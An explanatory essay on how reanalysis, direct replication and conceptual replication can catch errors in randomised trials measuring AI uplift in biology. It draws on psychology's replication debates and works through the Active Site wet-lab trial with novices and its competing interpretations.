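# Direct and conceptual replication as checks for errors in trials of AI assistance in biology

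## Uplift trials and the three ways to check one

An uplift trial measures how much an AI system improves what people can do. The organisers randomly assign participants to work with or without the system, give everyone the same task and compare the results. In biology, the group without AI can normally still use the internet, because the aim is to measure what a chatbot adds to search engines and online videos. The uplift is how much better people perform with the AI system than with the internet alone.

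An uplift trial can get the answer wrong. A grader can mark a failed attempt as a success, a script can drop a week of data, or random assignment can put the more capable people in one group by chance. To check the result, researchers can go back through the original records (reanalysis), run the same protocol again on new people (direct replication), or have another team design its own study of the same question (conceptual replication).

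### How a trial works and who relies on it

Researchers call each group in a trial an arm. They assign people to arms at random because people who choose to use AI probably differ from people who don't, in skill, patience or ways nobody measured. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average at the start, so a later difference in results comes from the AI or from chance.

Some trials recruit novices, because of the worry that AI lets untrained people do things that used to take years of training, and others recruit experts, because AI might make already capable people faster or better. Participants in a wet-lab study do physical laboratory work, while those in an in silico study only answer questions, write plans or use a computer. In both kinds of study, the organisers should fix the endpoint in advance. The endpoint is the result they will use to compare the arms, such as the share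 of people who finish a task by a deadline.

A post about one of these trials by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, explains why testing the AI system alone isn't enough, though it would be much cheaper. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work that was otherwise beyond them. The gap between a model's score and a user's score can be wide. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that models working alone often did better than novices working with them, so the novices were not making full use of the models.

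Uplift trials are one of several kinds of test that AI companies use to check their models for dangerous capabilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes how such tests appear in the companies' own safety policies, in voluntary commitments to the White House and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies publish the results in "model reports" and cite them to support claims about how risky a model is. A company may therefore withhold a useful model if a trial overstates uplift, or release a dangerous one if the trial understates it.

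Organisations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for the field, compares how four of them use the term. The research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute means help to bad actors in carrying out harmful tasks, and Anthropic's usage is close to that. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and when it does, it means the improvement from one model version to the next, with no humans in the comparison. The word also suggests a positive effect, but a trial can find that AI made no difference or made people perform worse.

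### An invented trial, with the arithmetic

Suppose a team recruits 100 novices and gives them four weeks to complete a harmless laboratory exercise. Fifty have only the internet and fifty have the internet plus an AI model. The endpoint is whether a person finishes in time, which a grader decides from the laboratory records. In the internet arm, 10 of 50 people (20%) finish, compared with 20 of 50 (40%) in the AI arm.

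The risk ratio is one proportion divided by the other, 40% / 20% = 2.0. The name comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually something bad. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The risk difference is 20 percentage points. Both are estimates from only 100 people. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, roughly the range of values that fit the data, is 1.04 to 3.8. The AI may therefore have barely raised the success rate or nearly quadrupled it.

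The p-value is the probability that random assignment alone would produce a gap at least this big, in either direction, if the AI made no difference. Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for counts like these, gives 4.9%, usually written p = 0.049. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so this one barely qualifies. It would fail the stricter limit of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for novel causal claims.

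Power is the probability that a study reports a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. Suppose the AI doubles the success rate from 20% to 40%. A trial with 50 people per arm will then give a significant result only about half the time. The team would need about 90 people per arm to reach 80% power, the customary target. A non-significant result from a small trial is therefore weak evidence that the AI made no difference.

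*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which piloted a wet-lab protocol with volunteers, concludes that aiming for statistical power makes no sense for uplift studies, and that a rich description of how AI changes people's behaviour is worth more than a yes-or-no answer. It argues that regulators are not currently in a go/no-go situation. That position seems fair for a pilot but less convincing for a company with a model to release, which does face something close to a yes-or-no decision.

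### Three checks on the invented trial

In a reanalysis, a second team asks for the data, the analysis code and the laboratory records, and recruits no new participants. Suppose they find that one of the 100 entries is wrong because the grader mistakenly passed someone in the AI arm who finished on day 29, a day late. Successes in the AI arm drop from 20 to 19, against 10 in the other arm. The risk ratio falls only from 2.0 to 1.9, but p rises to 0.077 and the result is no longer significant.

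In a direct replication, the second team recruits 100 new novices and keeps everything else as close to the original as it can, including the instructions, the exercise, the deadline, the grading rules and the AI model. If the first result was a fluke, a large enough rerun will probably show it. But the rerun also repeats any fault in the protocol. If the grading rules accept sloppy work as finished, they will do so in both studies, and the results can agree because of it. This is a shared flaw, a fault that two studies have in common and that their agreement therefore does not reveal.

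In a conceptual replication, the second team starts from the claim that AI helps novices complete basic laboratory work, and ideally copies nothing from the first team. It might use a different exercise and different participants, run the trial for three days instead of four weeks, and have experts score the quality of the work, where the first team recorded only whether people finished.

### Where the distinction comes from

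Discussions of replication usually start with the psychologist David Lykken. In *Statistical Significance in Psychological Research*, Lykken (1968) critiqued a study of psychiatric patients who saw frogs in Rorschach inkblots. Of 31 such patients, 19 had eating disorders on their charts, against 5 of 31 patients who saw no frogs. The original author took this as support for a theory about unconscious beliefs concerning birth. Lykken described the highly significant result to 20 colleagues, and their median estimate of the probability that the theory was true stayed at 1%. He concluded that significance is "perhaps the least important attribute of a good experiment". He wanted to know whether the finding would hold up if someone repeated the study, which depends on what counts as repeating it.

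Lykken distinguished three kinds of replication. The first, literal replication, duplicates the sampling, conditions, measurements and analysis exactly. Asking the original investigator to run more subjects is about as close as anyone can get. The second, operational replication, copies only the sampling and experimental procedures in the published report, and so tests whether other people get the same result by following them. His example is Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to be able to add. Hans's trainer had been standing where the horse could see him, but the written procedure left this out. When other people repeated the experiment without the trainer, Hans no longer gave the right answers.

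Lykken calls the third kind constructive replication. A competent investigator receives only a clear statement of the supposed fact and works out their own sampling, measurement and analysis. For the frog study, that might mean measuring how much patients ate instead of reading about it in the psychiatric notes. An operational replication tests whether the same methods give the same result, and a constructive one also tests whether those methods were valid.

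The terms "direct" and "conceptual" replication became common largely through Schmidt's 2009 paper *Shall we really do it again?*, in which Schmidt complained that replication had many meanings and hardly any systematic literature. Schmidt defined a direct replication as one that repeats an experimental procedure, and a conceptual replication as one that repeats earlier research "with different methods" (quoted in Hedges, 2019, *The Statistics of Replication*). Schmidt also listed five purposes of replication, and no single study can serve them all. As *Making Replication Mainstream* (Zwaan, Etz and colleagues, 2017) summarises them, a replication can guard against sampling error, control for artifacts, address fraud, test whether a result extends to other populations, or test the same hypothesis by a different procedure.

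The boundary between direct and conceptual replication is blurry, and philosophers still argue over what counts as a replication. Zwaan and colleagues say that a direct replication only has to recreate the elements that researchers currently believe are necessary for the effect. On this view, running the invented trial in another city would be a direct replication. It would be conceptual if researchers had a theoretical reason to expect a different effect there, for instance because the new recruits use chatbots every day and the original recruits had never used them.

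| Check | Participants | Protocol | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | The original ones | The original | Reproducibility check |
| Direct replication | New | The original, as closely as possible | Exact, literal or operational replication |
| Conceptual replication | New | New | Constructive replication, extension, alternative test |

Usage outside this scheme is inconsistent. Hedges uses "reproducibility" for getting the same answer from the same data and "replicability" for getting it from new data. But the best-known replication effort in psychology, which repeated 100 studies with new data, was called the Reproducibility Project, and the textbook chapter *Replication Studies* includes an apology for the confusion. Crandall and Sherman (2016) mention other authors who say "replicability" for an exact rerun and "repeatability" for a conceptual one. A reader who learns that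 somebody "failed to reproduce" a finding should check whether they collected new data.

### What a check may look for

"Coding error" has two meanings, and a trial can suffer from both. To a programmer, it is a mistake in the software that processes or analyses the data (a program error), such as a script that counts a blank cell as a failure when the grader had not yet assessed that person. To a social scientist, coding means sorting observations into categories, so a coding error is a result in the wrong category (a classification error), such as the day-29 finisher whom the grader passed. Rerunning the original script on the original spreadsheet can expose a program error but will repeat a classification error. To find a classification error, somebody has to check the laboratory records. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a 2026 estimate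 that, where researchers have to share their data and code, roughly one article in four has a non-trivial coding error, presumably of the programming kind.

A design flaw is a fault in the plan or conduct of the trial. People in the internet arm might secretly use a chatbot on their phones, which would shrink the measured uplift. The developer might update the model halfway through. Or the endpoint, finishing the exercise on time, might be a poor measure of whether a person could do real laboratory work. Any of these flaws can be present even when the data are free of errors and the code is correct.

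A hidden moderator is a condition that changes the size or direction of the effect but that nobody recorded or noticed. Lykken suspected one in the frog study. When he looked into repeating it at his own hospital, he found that he would have to search several thousand records to find 31 patients who saw frogs. Perhaps the other hospital had different patients, or perhaps an investigator who is interested in frogs tends to elicit them. In an uplift trial, the moderator could be how much practice people already have with AI. Hidden moderators are one source of heterogeneity, which is variation in the true effect between studies, beyond what sampling chance produces.

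Analyst choices are defensible decisions that another competent analyst could have made differently. For example, an analyst could reasonably use either of two tests on the corrected count of 19 against 10. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.077, which is not significant, while the ordinary chi-squared test, which many analysts would use first, gives p = 0.047, which is significant.

### How many trials there are to check

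By the middle of 2026 there had been only about nine uplift trials in biology, on a generous count that includes trials companies describe only in their own model reports. Seven of the nine were in silico. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews several of the main ones. OpenAI tested 100 people on planning a biological threat and found at most a mild, non-significant gain from GPT-4. RAND compared attack plans people made with and without a language model and found no significant difference in viability. Zhang gave novices eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

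Only two of the nine trials had participants do laboratory work. One is the pilot whose authors abandoned hypothesis testing. The other is the eight-week trial with 153 novices by the research group Active Site, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Nobody seems to have published a wet-lab trial with experts.

GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (randomised controlled trial) gives two reasons for the shortage. Long studies don't fit AI companies' release schedules, and people who can run a trial's operations are scarcer than money. The post calls for a new trial every six months or so.

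None of the five studies named here is a rerun of another. They differ in the task, the endpoint, the time allowed and often the AI model, and Chan and colleagues warn against comparing their uplift estimates directly. The company trials are even harder to repeat. McCaslin and colleagues found that model reports often omit basic details of method, and even a thorough report may describe a test on a version of a model that outsiders can't get.

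## The arguments for exact reruns and for new designs

Only about nine uplift trials exist, so whoever funds the next one has to choose between repeating an old protocol and designing a new one. Psychologists have argued about that choice for more than a decade. In 2011 a leading psychology journal published Daryl Bem's evidence that people could sense future events. Bem had used accepted research methods, and his colleagues began to doubt those methods, as *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology* (Earp and Trafimow, 2015) describes. A few years after Bem's paper, the Reproducibility Project found a significant effect in the original direction in only 36% of its reruns.

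### The case for exact reruns

The main argument for exact reruns is that null results from new designs are easy to dismiss. A team might report that AI helps novices with laboratory work when the result was a fluke. Other teams then test the idea with their own tasks and find no effect. Each can decide that its task was a bad choice, leave the data unpublished and try something else. Occasionally a team gets a positive result by chance and publishes it, so the literature ends up with the original fluke and several apparent confirmations.

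The psychologists Harold Pashler and Christine Harris made this argument in 2012, and Zwaan and colleagues adopt it, but only for conceptual replications that nobody preregistered. Doyen and colleagues, whom Earp and Trafimow quote, wrote more bluntly that "there is no such thing as a 'conceptual failure to replicate'". A failed exact rerun is harder to explain away, because the second team changed nothing that anyone thought was important. Simons (2014) goes furthest in *The Value of Direct Replication*, arguing that any competent researcher with enough statistical power should be able to obtain a reliable effect by following the same procedure, and that direct replication by several laboratories is the only way to verify that an effect is reliable.

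One reply is that a long run of successful conceptual replications could hardly exist unless the original finding was real. But Zwaan and colleagues point to several widely studied theories in psychology that had dozens or even hundreds of conceptual replications. These theories appear not to have held up when researchers reran the key studies, or when they pooled the published results and corrected for unpublished failures. Zwaan and colleagues therefore want the rerun first, since a team that skips it may spend years extending a false finding. Buck, in *We Should Do More Direct Replications in Science*, adds that only direct replication can show which features of the context matter to a result. That seems too strong, since a researcher can also vary a suspected feature on purpose within one experiment.

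Researchers also explain away failed reruns. Mitchell (2014) argues that when an experiment finds nothing, the most likely explanation is that the experimenter "mucked something up along the way". He thinks this is especially true of replications, because a theory and earlier findings both predict a positive result. Other critics blame changes in context, even ones as small as the lighting in the laboratory or whether the experimenter has a beard. Zwaan and colleagues reply that anyone can explain any failure this way, so a theory defended like this can never be shown to be wrong. They also ask how the original team happened to get the lighting right without knowing that it mattered. Anyone who thinks the lighting matters should run a study that varies it.

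That reply is convincing, but it weakens the contrast between direct and conceptual replication. Crandall and Sherman (2016), in *On the scientific superiority of conceptual replications for scientific progress*, point out that a motivated person can always find a reason to dismiss a failed rerun. They accept that people are more tempted to dismiss a failure when the design has changed, so the two kinds of replication differ in degree here.

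### The case for new designs

Crandall and Sherman start from an observation by the physicist Pierre Duhem, who wrote in 1906 that every experiment tests an idea and a method together. Earp and Trafimow put it in symbols:

T & (A₁ & A₂ & … & Aₙ) → O

T is the claim, O is the result it predicts and the As are auxiliary assumptions that connect the claim to observations. In the invented trial from the previous section, T is that AI helps novices do basic laboratory work. One A is that finishing the exercise on time is a fair measure of this, and another is that the grader treats both arms alike. If O fails to appear, then T or at least one A is false, but logic alone can't determine which. If O appears, that doesn't prove T, because a false A could have produced the same result. An exact rerun keeps all the As. A new design replaces some of them, so a fault in one of the old ones is less likely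 to affect both studies.

Crandall and Sherman give two examples from social psychology. The first is Jack Brehm's 1956 report that after people choose between two things, they rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. Researchers repeated the finding for decades, even with monkeys. Every direct replication also repeated a flaw that Chen and Risen pointed out in 2010. Participants sorted themselves into groups by choosing, which undermined the random assignment. A choice can also reveal a preference that was there all along but that the first rating was too crude to detect.

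The other example began with James Stoner's 1961 master's thesis. He found that people endorsed riskier decisions after discussing a set of stories in a group than they had on their own. Dozens of psychologists studied this "risky shift" over the next decade, many of them using Stoner's own stories, which happened to favour risk. In 1969 Moscovici and Zavalloni used different material and found that discussion pushes a group further in whichever direction it already leans, including towards caution. Stoner's result was real and repeatable, but he and his successors had misdescribed it.

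Stroebe and Strack argued in 2014 that a finding can be perfectly replicable and still be a poor test of a theory, and Rotello, Heit and Dubé made a related point about repeating a wrong measure. *A critique of Stroebe and Strack's Article*, on the blog Replication Index, dismissed Stroebe and Strack's paper as "repressive coping" by a field that didn't want to face its failures. That may be a fair criticism of the field's motives, but it doesn't refute their argument. Zwaan, a leading advocate of direct replication, had already conceded the point in *How valid are our replication attempts* (2013). He was preparing to rerun a well-known memory experiment when he and two colleagues agreed that the rerun would tell them about the original finding but less about the theory that predicted it.

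Zwaan and colleagues later gave a tougher answer: the original authors, reviewers and editors all accepted the method as a reasonable test, so it is inconsistent to disown it after a rerun fails. This argument works against an author who defended the method until the rerun failed, but not against a reader who doubted it from the start. Such a reader could point out that Brehm's reviewers presumably accepted his design too.

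New designs can also persuade people whom repetition does not convince. In the 1670s the astronomer Ole Rømer used the timing of eclipses of one of Jupiter's moons to infer that light travels at a finite speed. He repeated his observations for years, but the director of the Paris Observatory, Giovanni Cassini, kept proposing other explanations. According to Crandall and Sherman, agreement came only after 1729, when James Bradley reached the same conclusion from the apparent motion of stars.

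Crandall and Sherman also give a less reassuring example from Crandall's own work. He and his colleagues tested whether people become more politically conservative when they think less hard, using four studies in which people were drunk, distracted, short of time or told not to think too deeply. All four found the effect, and none was a rerun of another. Crandall and Sherman say that replacing one of them with a rerun would have weakened the paper. A supporter of exact reruns would want to know whether anyone had tried a fifth method and not reported it. Crandall and Sherman quote with approval the psychologist Paul Meehl, who said that scientists are more impressed by two replications of each of six very different experiments than by twelve replications of the same one. The mix Meehl preferred still includes more than one replication of each experiment.

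### If researchers reported every result

Preregistration means publicly posting a study's design and analysis plan before collecting the data, so outsiders can see that the study exists even if its results never appear. In a registered report, a journal also agrees to publish the study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. Neither practice works perfectly.

Much of the argument about selective publication would disappear if every result were published. If 40 teams test an AI system that makes no difference, each with its own design, about one will find a significant advantage for the AI arm by chance. That study will mislead a reader who can't see the other 39. The same is true of 40 exact reruns, but the original complaint was that conceptual replication gives researchers a better excuse to publish selectively.

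But a reader who sees a failed conceptual replication still has to decide whether the claim was wrong or the new task was unsuitable. To illustrate with made-up numbers, after the invented trial reports an advantage for AI, a reader might think there is a 60% chance that AI helps, a 20% chance that the result was a fluke and a 20% chance that a flaw in the protocol produced it. The flaw might be a grader who is more lenient towards the fluent notes that AI users hand in.

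A second study then has 80% power to detect a real effect and a 2.5% chance of finding a significant AI advantage where none exists. If the original trial was flawed, an exact rerun has the same flaw and an 80% chance of repeating the false result. A new design avoids the flaw, but its task has a 50% chance of being too easy or too hard to show any difference. Under Bayes' rule, each explanation's starting probability is multiplied by the chance of the new result under that explanation, and the three products are rescaled to add up to 100%. If an exact rerun succeeds, the products are 48% for a real effect, 0.5% for a chance finding and 16% for a flaw, so the probability that the effect is real is 48 out of 64.5, or 74%.

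| Second study | AI really helps | Fluke | Flaw in the first protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Exact rerun finds the advantage | 74% | 1% | 25% |
| Exact rerun does not | 34% | 55% | 11% |
| New design finds the advantage | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| New design does not | 47% | 26% | 26% |

Both camps are partly right. A failed rerun lowers the probability of the claim more than a failed new design does, as Pashler and Harris would expect. But a failed new design still lowers it from 60% to 47%, so Doyen and colleagues were exaggerating. A successful rerun nearly rules out a fluke but makes the flaw slightly more likely than before, because a flawed protocol tends to produce the same result again. A successful new design raises the probability of the claim by far the most.

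These results depend heavily on the 50% chance that the new task is unsuitable. If the second team were certain that its task was suitable, a failure would lower the probability that AI helps to 24%, below where a failed rerun would leave it. Crandall and Sherman want researchers to publish failed conceptual replications and to test new tasks and measures in advance, which would bring a team closer to that certainty and leave critics less room to dismiss a failure. The results also depend on the new design being free of the old flaw, which a team can't always know. Zwaan and colleagues concede that preregistration and registered reports may reduce how much researchers can learn from a direct replication, although they doubt that the need for one will ever disappear.

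### Objections to the distinction itself

Some philosophers think that both camps have misdescribed the choice. Feest (2019), in *Why Replication Is Overrated*, argues that nobody can call two experiments "the same" without assuming which features matter. Her example is the Mozart effect. In 1993 Rauscher, Shaw and Ky reported that people did better on a test of spatial reasoning after listening to a Mozart sonata. The cause might have been Mozart, the major key, or the fast tempo. Playing the sonata to new people can show that the improvement wasn't random, but not which of these produced it. Playing a different piece by Mozart doesn't settle it either, because anyone who does so has already assumed that the effect has to do with Mozart. Feest calls this the problem of conceptual scope.

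In Feest's account, critics then used other tests of spatial reasoning and found no effect, and Rauscher conceded that the effect was limited to the kind of reasoning her original test measured. Another critic suggested that upbeat music had simply put people in a good mood. Feest considers this work neither direct nor conceptual replication. She thinks research should proceed this way, with researchers designing experiments to expose particular systematic errors they suspect.

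Defenders of replication have two replies. The first is that researchers who say in advance that two designs test the same claim haven't assumed their conclusion, because the second study can still contradict the claim. The second is that nobody can look for systematic errors without some results that stay the same on repetition. The first reply answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't tell researchers which assumption was wrong when the studies disagree. Feest's question also applies to uplift trials. If the AI arm does better, the reason could be the information in the model's answers, encouragement that kept people going, or merely the convenience of asking in one place instead of searching many websites.

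Machery (2020), in *What Is a Replication?*, wants to drop the distinction between direct and conceptual replication. Researchers may treat each of an experiment's four components (participants, treatments, measurements and settings) as fixed or as a sample from a larger population. In his account, a replication draws a new sample of whatever the original sampled, while a study that changes a fixed component or samples from a different population is an extension. A second trial with a different laboratory exercise would therefore be a replication of the invented trial if the original exercise stands for basic laboratory exercises in general, but an extension if the claim covers only that exercise.

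Critics reply that researchers rarely know the boundaries of these populations. Nobody has a list of all basic laboratory exercises, so under a strict reading almost any repeat might count as an extension. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, find that Machery's account differs little from the existing one, which sorts replications by purpose, and that it is too restrictive about what researchers may generalise. Matarese, in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, calls it a misleading "semantic shift". Machery's account is still useful in practice, because a team that applies it must state which parts of its trial represent a larger population.

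*What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) defines a replication as any study whose outcome, whichever way it falls, would change confidence in the earlier claim. It rejects the everyday definition, repeating a procedure to see whether the finding recurs, as "intuitive, easy to apply, and incorrect". Munger, in *Against Replication*, objects that this redefines the word to make social science look more like natural science. It does redefine the word, but it also stops researchers from calling a study a replication if they would dismiss its failure. The older terms remain useful because direct and conceptual replications catch different errors.

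### When the worry is a false "no uplift"

Most of these authors were worried about studies reporting effects that don't exist. A risk assessor also worries about a trial that finds no uplift when the AI does help people. Feest cites Fiedler, Kutzner and Krueger, who argued in 2012 that a narrow focus on avoiding false positives can harm research. In uplift trials, that focus could also harm people outside research.

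After a trial finds no significant difference, a reader might think there is a 50% chance that AI makes no difference, a 25% chance that the trial missed a real effect by bad luck, and a 25% chance that a flaw hid one, perhaps because people in the internet arm were secretly using chatbots. If an exact rerun with 80% power also finds no significant difference, then by the same method as before, the chance that AI makes no difference rises only to 62%. The chance of bad luck falls to 6%, and the chance of a hidden flaw rises to 31%.

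More reruns would not help much with that 31%. Earp and Trafimow imagine someone who starts at 50 to 1 in favour of a finding and then hears of ten failed replications. For each failure they multiply the odds by 0.5 to 0.8, depending on the replication's quality, and end up at 0.54 to 1, slightly against the finding. That is reasonable if each failure is new evidence. But if the exercise is so hard that almost nobody in either arm can finish it, ten exact reruns will give ten null results, and we will learn very little about AI from the last nine.

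When a first study finds an effect and a differently designed one doesn't, supporters of the effect can blame the new design. That defence is much weaker when the first trial finds no uplift and a differently designed one does. The company can say that the new task was easier or the participants more capable, but "no uplift" is a claim about what people can do with the model in general, so one sound counterexample refutes it. A person who wants to misuse the model can also choose whichever approach works best. The new task must still resemble something dangerous, because help with an easy exercise may not carry over to a hard one.

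An effect that appears only under particular conditions can still matter in trials of AI assistance in biology. Zwaan and colleagues say there is little reason to expect practical relevance from findings that depend on a complicated mix of circumstances, which makes sense for a theory of human behaviour. But if an AI model helps only people who question it persistently and in a certain way, the average novice in a trial may gain nothing, while a determined person may find that way of questioning by trial and error.

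Selective publication could make uplift look larger or smaller than it is. Journals have tended to prefer significant results, which would inflate it. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer a null result, and it decides what goes into its own model report. Preregistration would help with both problems if companies preregister too.

Mitchell was suspicious of null results from people who tried to replicate a finding. If a first trial finds no uplift, the same suspicion is a reason to check whether the organisers made mistakes that could have hidden it before anyone relies on the result. Trials that do find uplift also need checking, because a lenient grader can make uplift appear where there is none.

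Crandall and Sherman prefer new designs but make an exception where a result may shape policy, as in trials of psychotherapy. They call exact replication necessary and "ethically mandated" in such cases, because the specific treatment matters at least as much as the idea behind it. This reasoning applies only partly to uplift trials. An uplift trial also informs policy, and the AI model in it may be the product the company wants to release, but the laboratory exercise is a harmless stand-in for what the assessor fears. This suggests keeping the model fixed and varying the task.

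Varying the task too freely brings back the problem of false positives. If an AI model has no effect on anyone's performance and 20 teams each test it with a different design, there is a 40% chance that at least one team will find a significant advantage for the AI arm. An assessor who fears false negatives will be inclined to believe that team. A larger exact rerun of its trial would show whether the result was a fluke.

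## Stating the claim and listing where it could be wrong

Before anyone reruns or redesigns a trial, they should write down which claim they want to check and where the trial could have gone wrong. The Active Site trial is a good one to practise on because it is the largest uplift trial with laboratory work, and readers have drawn at least three different conclusions from it. A check that could overturn one of these conclusions may have no bearing on the others.

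### What the trial did and found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial in which 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience came to one laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The 76 people in the internet arm could use search engines, videos and online textbooks. The 77 in the AI arm could also use the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

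Together, the five tasks use low-risk materials to imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three are "core" tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two are a pipetting exercise and a measurement of RNA. The organisers stated a goal for each task but gave no instructions, so participants had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

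The endpoint was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the AI arm managed it, and five in the internet arm.

| Outcome | AI arm | Internet arm | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (the endpoint) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
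| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |

A one-sided p-value counts only gaps in the AI arm's favour. A two-sided test, like the one used for the invented trial, would give a p-value of about 0.1 for the cell-culture result. The AI arm also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

Partial progress looks better for AI. The team split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. (The figure in Active Site's public summary is 16 of 17, probably because it counts only the core tasks.) This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so a small early lead can reappear at every later step. Also, the first step of each task is only the participant's own report of having started.

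The choice of cut-off also affects the result. At a late step in the virus task, the AI arm was ahead under a lenient cut-off. The preregistered milestone used the same measurement with a stricter cut-off, and ten people in each arm passed it.

A separate analysis avoids the double counting by using only the furthest step each person reached. In this analysis, the probability that AI helped is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. After seeing the results, the team also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range is 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect and a small harmful effect.

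### Claim one: no large effect for these novices with these models

Active Site's summary says the data give "some confidence there was not a large effect", which could be right or wrong depending on what "large" means.

The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% in the internet arm and 40.4% in the AI arm, a difference of 21.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the actual difference runs from 9.9 points in the internet arm's favour to 6.9 points in the AI arm's favour, so a difference as large as the planned one is very unlikely. But the planned rates also give a risk ratio of 2.15, which is within the interval for the ratio (0.24 to 2.62), so the results are still compatible with AI having doubled these novices' chances of success.

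Success rates would probably rise if people had more time, and the same relative effect would then add more percentage points. Doubling a 30% success rate adds 30 points, compared with 6.6 points for a 6.6% rate. A careful version of the claim is that eight weeks' access to mid-2025 models did not raise the share of novices who completed the core tasks by more than about seven percentage points.

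The obvious check is a rerun with more people, which would need roughly 250 per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate. Reanalysis can help less here, because a couple of wrong entries can't have hidden a significant advantage for the AI arm. With five successes in the internet arm, the AI arm would have needed 13. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants can change the result, and two more successes would indeed have put the AI arm ahead, though not significantly. The cell-culture result is much more fragile, since a single extra success in the AI arm would have brought p down to about 0.04.

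### Claim two: hands-on skill is the barrier

Some readers went further and proposed explanations for the result. The Connected Ideas Project, a newsletter, notes that participants often rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual AI model, and suggests that watching a demonstration may matter more than reading instructions. The trial's authors also offer this as one possible explanation. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, reads the trial alongside Zhang's study, in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on written problems. The two studies differ in too many other ways for this contrast to show that AI supplies the knowledge and that the remaining obstacle is a lack of manual skill.

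The results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet it is the core task with the strongest evidence that AI helped. Molecular cloning is the only task where the AI arm did worse, and much of its difficulty was intellectual. Bad advice seems to have been part of the problem, at least in this task, because the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People in the AI arm first requested materials sooner than people in the internet arm, but both arms requested the correct materials at similar rates.

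The YouTube rating is also hard to interpret. People in the AI arm used AI more often than any single website, but they could choose among models from three companies, so those who found AI most helpful may have split their votes among them.

An exact rerun can't test this claim, because participants would have the same skills and get the same sort of advice. A reanalysis could check the chat logs and laboratory notebooks to see whether people failed after following bad advice or after carrying out good advice badly. METR's post about the trial, written by one of its senior authors, describes this as an unsolved practical problem, since someone has to find the wrong advice in hundreds of pages. A new trial could test the claim more directly by first giving a random half of each arm some hands-on teaching. If manual skill is the barrier, AI should make more difference to the people who were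 taught.

### Claim three: AI poses little biological risk

METR's post says the trial suggests a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from benchmark scores, but not that the risk is small. The trial directly tested only one threat, a novice using AI to do laboratory work. It didn't directly test whether AI helps a team of experts design something new, and experts are better placed to notice when a model is wrong.

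*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, provides some evidence on how far the trial should change a person's view of the overall risk. They surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before anyone knew the result. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet arm and 27% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. Respondents also estimated the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage.

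Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the result. Their median estimate for the outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The result had surprised most of them but changed their view of the risk only modestly. They still thought such trials were relevant. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat with newer models in which 25% of the AI arm succeeded against 5% of the internet arm, the median rose to 0.7%.

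These are opinions, and the outbreak question includes accidents and attacks that didn't involve AI, so the numbers don't measure the risk from AI alone. But the respondents were right not to treat the trial as conclusive about biological risk in general. No replication of it, however large, would be conclusive either, because that would take evidence about experts, newer models and the stages of an attack that the trial left out.

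### Errors that the safeguards make unlikely

The next step for the first claim is to list the errors that could have produced the result. The organisers had already guarded against several of these errors.

The team registered the endpoint before participants started work, so the results can't have influenced that choice. They registered the full analysis plan before they knew who was in which arm. They changed the statistical test and some thresholds, but finalized these before unblinding. The pooled estimate of 1.4 is less protected from this kind of influence, because the team decided on that analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

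A lenient grader, like the one in the invented trial, is also an unlikely source of error. Participants submitted samples under secret codes, staff mixed samples from both arms, and assessors didn't know which arm a sample came from. Most of the criteria were also instrument readings. But participants knew their own arm, which could have affected their effort. Those with an AI model might also have been quicker to report starting a task, which would favour the AI arm at the first recorded step.

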